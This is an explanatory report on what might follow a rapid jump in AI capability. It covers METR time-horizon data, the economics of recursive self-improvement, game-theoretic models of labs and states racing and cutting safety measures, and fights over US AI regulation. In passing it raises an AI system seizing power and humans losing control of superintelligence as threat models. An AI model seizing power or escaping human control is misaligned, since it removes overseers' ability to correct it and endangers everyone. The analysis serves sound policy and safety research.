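# After a leap in AI capability: state control of AI companies, great-power agreements, weakened safeguards, infrastructure breakdown and wide access

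## What kind of jump is meant, and what futures might follow?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy, science or military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. No system has had effects that large yet. Researchers who study what would come afterwards worry most about a capability jump, which is a gain in AI ability so large and fast that institutions cannot adapt at their usual pace. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on the institution. A parliament can spend years on a law and diplomats longer on a treaty, so two years of progress that look gradual to an engineer might still be a jump for a legislature.

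The most likely source of a jump is a frontier lab, a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs train their models using computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Much of AI politics follows from chips being easier to control than weights. Chips are physical and expensive, so a government can count them and stop them at a border, whereas weights are a file that can be easily copied.

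The route to a jump that gets the most attention is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, making progress rapid and self-reinforcing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that this feedback loop could run through software, chip design, chip production or the whole economy. A software-only loop would probably be the most abrupt, since it needs no new factories.

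Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI capable of any intellectual task that humans can perform. Superintelligence would far outperform humans in every field. Some 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they wanted governments to watch for particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, and to worry less about whether a system counts as AGI.

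### How near the present is to a jump

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely shared measure of progress. It times human experts on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve showing how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a person's day job. The tasks are self-contained, a program can mark the answers, and the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

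By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. This second-hand figure is close to the four-month doubling on METR's earlier chart. The update also tested judgment, and the models did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff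 considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness bears directly on whether AI can take over the improvement of AI.

Evidence from inside a lab is scarcer. Anthropic gave outside reviewers eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's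 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees guessed that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

A doubled pace is not yet an explosion. The question is whether the loop could keep accelerating by itself, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for that. Hold the number of human researchers and the stock of compute fixed. Let $a$ be the percentage by which the flow of new algorithmic improvements rises when existing algorithms get 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. This term captures whether ideas become harder to find. Let $b$ be the percentage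 rise in that flow from 1% more capable models, and $c$ the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if

$$a + b \times c > 1$$

With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8. In this case AI speeds up research, but growth still fades without a continuing supply of new people or chips. Shortages of data, experiments or human judgment would lower $b$ and could stop an acceleration that had already begun.

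To estimate roughly whether the condition currently holds, the nine economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results. By their calibration, it holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggested that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The economists therefore concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though they noted that the return has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the nine added that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

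The 9% and 1.9 figures are compatible because Anthropic's compute was still growing, and an acceleration that depends on growing inputs may not continue once they stop growing. But the 9% comes from a back-of-the-envelope calculation in September, and METR's assessment drew on newer, unreleased models, so the margin below 15% is not very reliable.

Commentators interpret the same months very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz extrapolates to recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves itself without people, in under a year, but grants that the estimates could be wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's records of real research work. In those records, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart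 predict. Naam's data are closer to actual work, and METR's own results on judgment support the same conclusion. These findings do not contradict the speed-up at Anthropic, which concerns well-defined tasks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says of models that design their own successors, "We are not there yet". On this evidence, a jump has not happened, but one within a few years is a serious possibility.

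### Five futures and two questions

If such a leap happens, the possible aftermaths differ in how many actors control the strongest systems and how tightly those actors are constrained.

A government that comes to see a frontier lab as a military asset may take control of it. It can nationalise the company by taking ownership, or use law, contracts or pressure to gain a say over key decisions, which is known as soft nationalisation. This reduces the number of actors, perhaps to one per great power. The state can then constrain the lab while facing few constraints itself.

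Great powers might restrict each other through an accord, which here means any agreement between states on AI, from a spoken understanding to a treaty. A few actors would still hold the strongest systems, and the limits on them would be only as tight as the parties could verify.

If rivals cannot agree, each may weaken its safeguards because it expects the others to do so. In this race to the bottom, a handful of companies or states mostly loosen limits they set for themselves, by cutting back on testing and security and becoming less willing to delay a release.

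Electricity, payments or communications might break down because someone attacks them with AI or because their operators depend on AI systems that fail together. This future doesn't fit the two questions well because it is an event that could happen under any of the others, which are ways of holding power. It could start in the most ways if many actors operated under loose constraints, but dependence on one system would create a single point of failure.

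Finally, powerful systems may spread to more states, companies, groups and individuals. This proliferation can happen through theft or imitation, or when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run. Many actors then have these systems, and constraints on their use are weak because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

An AI system that seizes power for itself is a danger inside all five, and has no separate place on the map.

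### What decides between them

The speed of a jump matters most in combination with the size of the leader's lead. If two labs are on the same curve, six months apart, and the length of tasks their models can handle doubles every four months, the leader's models handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the follower's. If progress quickens until task length doubles every two months, the same six-month lead means tasks eight times as long. Task length is a crude measure of power, but the arithmetic shows why a fast jump makes small leads look valuable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme version of this belief, in which automated research widens any gap without limit and even a slight lead becomes insurmountable.

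Being first may not bring a large or lasting advantage. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether being first matters so much, since a fast follower with enough compute might get the same benefits. Barnett and Scher expect rivals to steal advanced models from poorly defended companies, which would quickly erase a lead. Leading in building models also doesn't guarantee leading in using them. Participants at the Capitol meeting noted that China currently puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than on frontier breakthroughs.

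The third variable is whether governments notice in time, and the evidence is discouraging. The Capitol participants thought the US government lacked the institutional capacity to respond. There is also no obvious warning sign. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists model an infection. In that model, self-amplification need not start at any particular level of ability, and steady baseline productivity can produce rapid progress without it. A government watching test scores could therefore miss the start of self-amplification, or infer it when it had not occurred.

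It could also be watching the wrong models. The technical document for one of Anthropic's public models gave a speed-up of 1.7, while METR's higher figure included models that the company had not released. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public cannot fully check the review, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others to go faster. That is a fair worry, but it also means that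 early notice depends on who is given access inside the company.

A fast jump, a long lead over rivals and an alert government make state control attractive. If the jump is just as fast but rivals are close behind, a race to the bottom on safeguards is more likely, unless governments notice early enough to negotiate. A slow jump leaves time for great powers to reach an agreement, but also for followers to copy the technology, which would widen access. Infrastructure breakdown becomes more likely whenever attackers or careless operators adopt new systems before defences are ready.

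### Other maps of the same ground

Barnett and Scher sort possible futures by the strategy that governments adopt. In Off Switch and Halt, the world builds the means to stop dangerous AI work and eventually uses them. In the US National Project, Washington races for superintelligence and for control over everyone else's AI. In Light-Touch, governments leave companies largely alone, roughly as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario's risk of loss of control over AI, misuse, war and the permanent entrenchment of a bad order. The National Project scores high on everything except misuse, while Light-Touch scores high on loss of control and misuse. Off Switch and Halt scores low on everything except entrenchment, where it scores in the middle. These ratings are the judgments of two people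 who already favour a halt and regard loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligence. A reader who doubts that premise would probably rank the scenarios differently.

RAND's framework sorts futures into eight scenarios along two axes. One runs from development by a single actor to development by many. The other records who gains: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development stops. The axes influence each other, a weakness that Pavel and colleagues acknowledge. The second axis also classifies futures by results, when a planner might want causes, and it defines those results from the US point of view. Classifying futures by how tightly something constrains the actors avoids both problems, but doesn't show who wins.

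| Future | Holders of the strongest systems | Constraint on them | Nearest in Barnett and Scher | Nearest in Pavel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State control | One or a few states | Tight on labs, loose on states | US National Project | The New '90s (US leads); Authoritarian Advantage (China leads) |
| Accord | A few states and their labs | Tight if the parties can check it | Off Switch and Halt | The Corked Bottle (development halts) |
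| Race to the bottom | A few rivals | Loose and loosening | Light-Touch; US National Project | Cold War 2 |
| Infrastructure breakdown | Any number | Any | None; part of the misuse risk | None |
| Wide access | Many | Very loose | Light-Touch | The Wild Frontier |

The scenarios match only roughly. Threat of Sabotage has no row of its own because it combines the restraint of an accord with the hostility of a race. Breakdown has no close counterpart in either study.

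Amadori and colleagues sort beliefs about advanced AI into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence can neutralise all opponents. Under the extinction doctrine, AI will be just as powerful but nobody will be able to control it, so the likely result is human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic and military order. The doctrines therefore differ on whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn that order and whether its operators could control it. Many experts give some weight to more than one doctrine, but leaders' beliefs still help determine which future follows. A president convinced of dominance has a motive to seize labs and race rivals, one convinced of extinction has a motive to seek an international agreement, and one who expects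 only replacement may see no need for either.

### Why a scenario is not a forecast

A scenario begins with assumptions and works out what would follow if they held, whereas a forecast gives an outcome a probability, and events can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and transformative, consulted the literature, conducted 26 interviews, and chose eight high-impact futures over the most probable ones. Their method can expose the assumptions a plan depends on and the signposts that would show them failing, but it cannot establish how likely any of the eight futures is. Barnett and Scher likewise call their four scenarios "illustrative in nature".

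Adding vivid detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true as told, so a plausible story is easy to mistake for a probable one. If a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a 33% chance of coming true. Even *AI 2027*, whose stated goal is predictive accuracy, describes its scenario as one of many possible futures.

The jump itself is also an assumption. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes plateaus in capability among the pathways it covers, and a plateau would give governments far more time. The five futures can also overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. For example, a state could control its leading lab and sign an agreement with its main rival while thousands of people ran open-weight copies of an older model.

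## Why might rivals drop safety measures to stay ahead?

Safety work takes time. A lab that spends three months testing a model starts on the next one three months later, so a rival that skips the tests gains on it. If both labs skip tests to gain time, the result is a race to the bottom, in which safety falls and neither lab gets further ahead. Whether this happens depends on what the rivals stand to win, how much danger they see and what they expect of each other. Researchers can vary these factors one at a time using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

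### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling $\mu$, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets a payoff of 0, however careful the losers were.

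A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling on ability, $\mu$, sets how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. When $\mu$ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

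"Stable" here means a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The safety level $s$ that results depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, $s = \mu/(en)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability $x$, $s = x/(en - e + 1)$.
- If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins with $s = \Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team.

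In each case $s$ cannot exceed 1. Suppose there are two teams with full enmity and $\mu = 2$, and neither knows any capability. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it already had an even chance of winning, so it also adds half a point of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel, nobody benefits from the first cut, and the risk is zero. Other cases are worse. With $\mu = 2$ throughout, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

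| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable each team is. A team that learns it is weak compensates by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a close second cuts safety until the second has nothing to gain by cutting further. Armstrong and his co-authors thought researchers in 2013 were close to having no such knowledge, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Labs today can study each other's products and test scores, so they have probably lost the protection that ignorance gave.

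The pattern has exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information. When capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the risk. At $\mu = 5$ and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because a weak team taking chances then rarely wins.

The model leaves out one option, which is not to build the AI at all.

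### One example, three games

Suppose two rivals can each race or hold back, with invented payoffs. Winning is worth 100, losing 20 and disaster 0, and if both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races, it causes a disaster with probability $q$ and otherwise wins. If both race, disaster has probability $p$, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. A lone racer therefore expects $100(1-q)$ and its rival $20(1-q)$. If both race, each expects $60(1-p)$.

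| Chance of disaster | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ = 10%, $p$ = 20% | 60 | 90 | 18 | 48 |
| $q$ = 50%, $p$ = 60% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 24 |
| $q$ = 50%, $p$ = 90% | 60 | 50 | 10 | 6 |

With the low risks, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 90 instead of 60 if the other restrains itself and 48 instead of 18 if the other races. So both race and get 48, though both could have had 60 by restraining themselves.

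At 50% and 60%, a side does better to restrain if its rival restrains (60 against 50) and to race if its rival races (24 against 10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on how much the sides trust each other. With these numbers, a side should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to do so.

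If the chance of disaster is 50% when one side races and 90% when both do, each side does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. When the rival holds back, restraint yields 60 and racing yields 50. When the rival races, restraint yields 10 and racing yields 6, because joining the race raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

Much of the dispute over AI races is about which row describes the world. The argument "if we don't build it, they will" assumes the first row, and the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that assumption. Formal arguments for the first row can be weak. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone therefore loses security, so every state races. But the formula has no term for disaster, so racing remains attractive in it no matter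 how dangerous racing is.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, put both the prize and the danger in. Let $A$ be the value of reaching AGI first and $B$ the value of coming second. Let $x$ be the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, and $c$ the cost that haste imposes on both. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

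$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

and a stag hunt when the inequality runs the other way. With $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.1$, the left side is 32, so the expected cost of haste must exceed 32 before restraint can hold. The third row of the table can't arise in their model, because they assume that one hasty country does all the damage and a second adds none. A country in their model therefore always answers racing with racing. If two hasty countries are more dangerous than one, that result may fail.

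In their version with repeated decisions, restraint may last for years while AGI seems distant, then fail as it comes close. Each round, AGI may arrive and end the game, and until then countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If careful development brings higher returns in the meantime, countries weigh that benefit against the temptation to race for AGI. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the temptation gets only a ninth as much weight as the benefit. At 50%, the two get equal weight.

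*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region" in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a net loss, because letting a rival go first looks worse. Each firm also counts only its own share of the harm from a catastrophe. With two firms, the total harm is twice what either one considers, so both deploy earlier than is best for society, even if each honestly assesses the danger to itself.

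### When would a selfish state stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before a state preferred a moratorium out of self-interest alone. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A pausing state is slower but safe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does harm $C$ to each state, and $C$ can be far larger than 1.

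A state whose rival pauses should also pause when

$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, $P$ is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and $\sigma$ measures how unpredictable the contest is. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1.6. A similar formula gives a second threshold, about 8.9, above which a state should pause even if its rival races. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, both pause without needing to trust each other.

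If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, it prefers to pause once $C$ passes about 1.35, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until $C$ reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard takes advantage of the pause. Roussel and his co-authors call this "Subversion".

A threshold of 1.6 seems low, since it requires only that catastrophe be 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would rate catastrophe as far worse than that. But the threshold depends on the 15% figure, which the preprint bases loosely on surveys of AI researchers. At 5%, close to the median extinction forecast the preprint cites, the threshold rises to 2.9.

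The model's "moratorium" is really a cautious race, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins. A real halt would deny both states that prize, so the result supports careful development more directly than it supports a ban. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

The study also claims that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. It cites expert statements, summits, new safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is decent evidence about the public, but the value of $C$ that matters is the one a few leaders have in mind.

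### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman try to show that these assumptions count against racing.

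If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. Keeping the project secret doesn't solve this, because a rival whose spies get in can keep pace, and one that is shut out has more reason to attack. A decisive advantage also requires very rapid progress, since slower progress would let others catch up, but rapid progress leaves the least time to develop ways to control the system. A system that can overpower any foreign army would also give the few people who command it the same power at home, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

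They conclude that states face a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma", and that imperfect checking would be enough to sustain restraint. How imperfect the checking can be depends on the payoffs. Their sample numbers, read in the order that makes the game a trust dilemma, are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. With these payoffs, a state would restrain if it thought its rival was at least 11% likely to do so, compared with 58% in the example above. Their optimism about checking therefore depends heavily on the assumption that racing alone is almost worthless.

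A rational state could still race to build superintelligence even if it feared losing control of the technology. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, it will build. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse that decision. Someone who expects AI to bring a useful but not decisive lead has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear a war over it.

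*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) makes a similar argument but is less certain about its steps. The three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The paper finds it hard to predict whether a state would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. An evident intelligence explosion, or a false belief that a first strike had become possible, could make an attack more likely.

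They also doubt that China is racing at all. At least in public, Beijing does not clearly talk or act as though it wants to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has loosened its own limits on chip sales to China, which is odd if it is in a race. However, Roussel and his co-authors mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a superintelligence roadmap backed by over $53 billion. This is a company's plan rather than the state's, but it is enough to add to suspicion. In a stag hunt, suspicion can be enough to prevent cooperation, so loud American talk of a race could start one.

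Of the remedies discussed, sharing safety research requires the least trust, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But shared research could also make racing more tempting by making it less dangerous. If it lowered $q$ from 50% to 10% and $p$ from 60% to 20% in the payoff example, the game would change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had been restraining each other might then start to race and accept a 20% chance of disaster.

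### Beliefs, prizes and divided governments

In most of these models, both sides have the same view of the danger. If instead one side believes the first row of the payoff table and the other believes the second, the optimist races whatever the other side does. The pessimist would prefer joint restraint, but it expects the optimist to race, so it races too. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race, and convincing the more worried side of the danger achieves little unless it becomes so worried that it would rather lose than race. Rendall and his co-authors make a related point about the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors judge a risk separately and the least cautious one determines what happens.

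The gap between the rewards for first and second place matters just as much. In the RAND formula, changing the values of first and second place from 100 and 20 to 70 and 50 cuts the cost needed for stable restraint from 32 to 8. In the Roussel model, lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold to about 0.8. Evidence that followers can copy or steal the leader's work should therefore make leaders less inclined to race, if they believe it. Abraham et al. note that coming second might even be better, if the follower learns from the pioneer's costs and mistakes.

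The assumption I find least realistic in these models is that a country is a single player.

The RAND report assumes that governments steer their companies, but several American labs are also racing each other, so an agreement between two governments might not stop the race at home. A company facing ruin if it falls behind may accept risks that its country would refuse. Governments are divided too, and Roussel and his co-authors point out that an American president is focused on the next election, which can reward a visible win now more than preventing a danger that might arrive later. According to Rendall and his co-authors, much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from technology firms, which have a commercial interest in it.

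### The case for racing

Some people argue that the danger is a reason to race, because if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it should be the most careful developer. Suppose a careful lab's victory would end in disaster 10% of the time and a careless rival's 40%. If the careful lab drops out, the risk is 40%. If it competes, wins half the time and keeps its standards, the risk falls to 25%. But if competing pushes both labs to cut corners, so that their risks rise to 30% and 60%, the overall risk is 45%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. The argument depends on how much competition lowers the labs' safety standards, which these models cannot measure.

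Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it during an intelligence explosion and spend the time on safety. The model of Armstrong and his co-authors partly supports him, since closer races are more dangerous in it when all capabilities are public. The winner's safety is then its lead divided by enmity, so at full enmity a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.9 means a 10% chance.

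In that model, however, the lead comes from greater ability. A country that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up some of the safety it hoped to gain from its lead. The leading country must also decide to use its lead to slow down and work on safety, and it can always find a reason to wait another month, especially if it doesn't know how close its rival is. Rendall and his co-authors add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China letting America reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepting American terms or losing a confrontation that does only tolerable damage. The plan also depends on a US government that cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

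In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could also make relations between states more stable. The collection asks whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. If the ambiguity is the main danger, reaching AGI sooner would shorten that period. But this helps only if AGI settles the uncertainty, and a sudden shift in power could just as easily give the losing side a reason to strike.

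*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These preparations are useful in all three rows of the payoff table, so a government could make them without knowing which game it is playing. They could also make coming second less frightening, which would reduce the pressure to drop safety measures, but they would not make a rival's system safer.

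## Are governments and companies loosening their rules?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In November it delayed training its next model to improve those safeguards. Governments have been just as inconsistent. A change is part of a race to the bottom only if it weakens a safeguard and was made out of fear of losing to a rival. Repealing a law because it was badly drafted doesn't count, nor does replacing a test because it no longer works.

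Motives are hard to establish. A politician may cite China to justify a deregulation he wanted anyway, and a company may present a commercial decision as a technical one. The stated reason is therefore not enough to show whether the change would have happened without the rival.

### What happened with taxes, labour and pollution

Economists have looked for races to the bottom for decades, and corporate tax is the clearest case. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that they responded to each other's tax cuts, but only where capital could cross borders freely. In the paper's model, the lifting of capital controls explained nearly all of the predicted fall in rates.

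Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, found that countries tended to have weaker labour standards when standards abroad were weaker. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, so a country can join a race to the bottom by enforcing its laws less, without repealing them.

The evidence for a race to loosen environmental rules is weaker. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri (2025) cites in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concluded that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technology. Standards sometimes rise, as when carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emissions limits and other states then adopted similar ones. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995).

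Standards tend to fall when businesses can easily leave and to rise when a strict government controls a market they need. Both conditions apply to AI, because a lab can train a model almost anywhere but wants customers in California and Europe. AI differs from tax competition, though, because governments that cut taxes are competing for the same companies, whereas the US government mainly fears Chinese companies that it doesn't regulate and that were never going to move to America.

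### Washington against the states

President Trump gave competition as one reason for acting against state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He also gave three reasons that have little to do with China. He argued that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow, that some laws push "ideological bias" into models, and that some reach beyond a state's borders.

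The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The administration wants preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, but only Congress can pass a new statute to do that. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A year of further attempts has produced no statute, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

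| Date | Federal move | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Preemption clause for the annual defence bill | Left out of the bill |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, with no court ruling yet on the task force's case against state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | A proposal to Congress |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | Not law |
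| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws are already preempted | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision to let stricter state laws stand |

The June draft, described in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), had support from both parties. The politics have since turned against preemption. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, and the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author may go ahead without her Republican partner. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety tests and not to preempt state laws, according to *State AG News* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

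Federal pressure can still weaken rules without a new law. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

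Colorado's motive is less certain. In May it replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one based on notices to consumers, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The timing suggests that the state gave in to federal pressure, but the governor had worried when he signed the original that it would hamper innovation in Colorado, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). That worry is closer to the tax pattern, in which a state fears losing business to its neighbours. Industry groups encourage that fear. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, warned at a December debate that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

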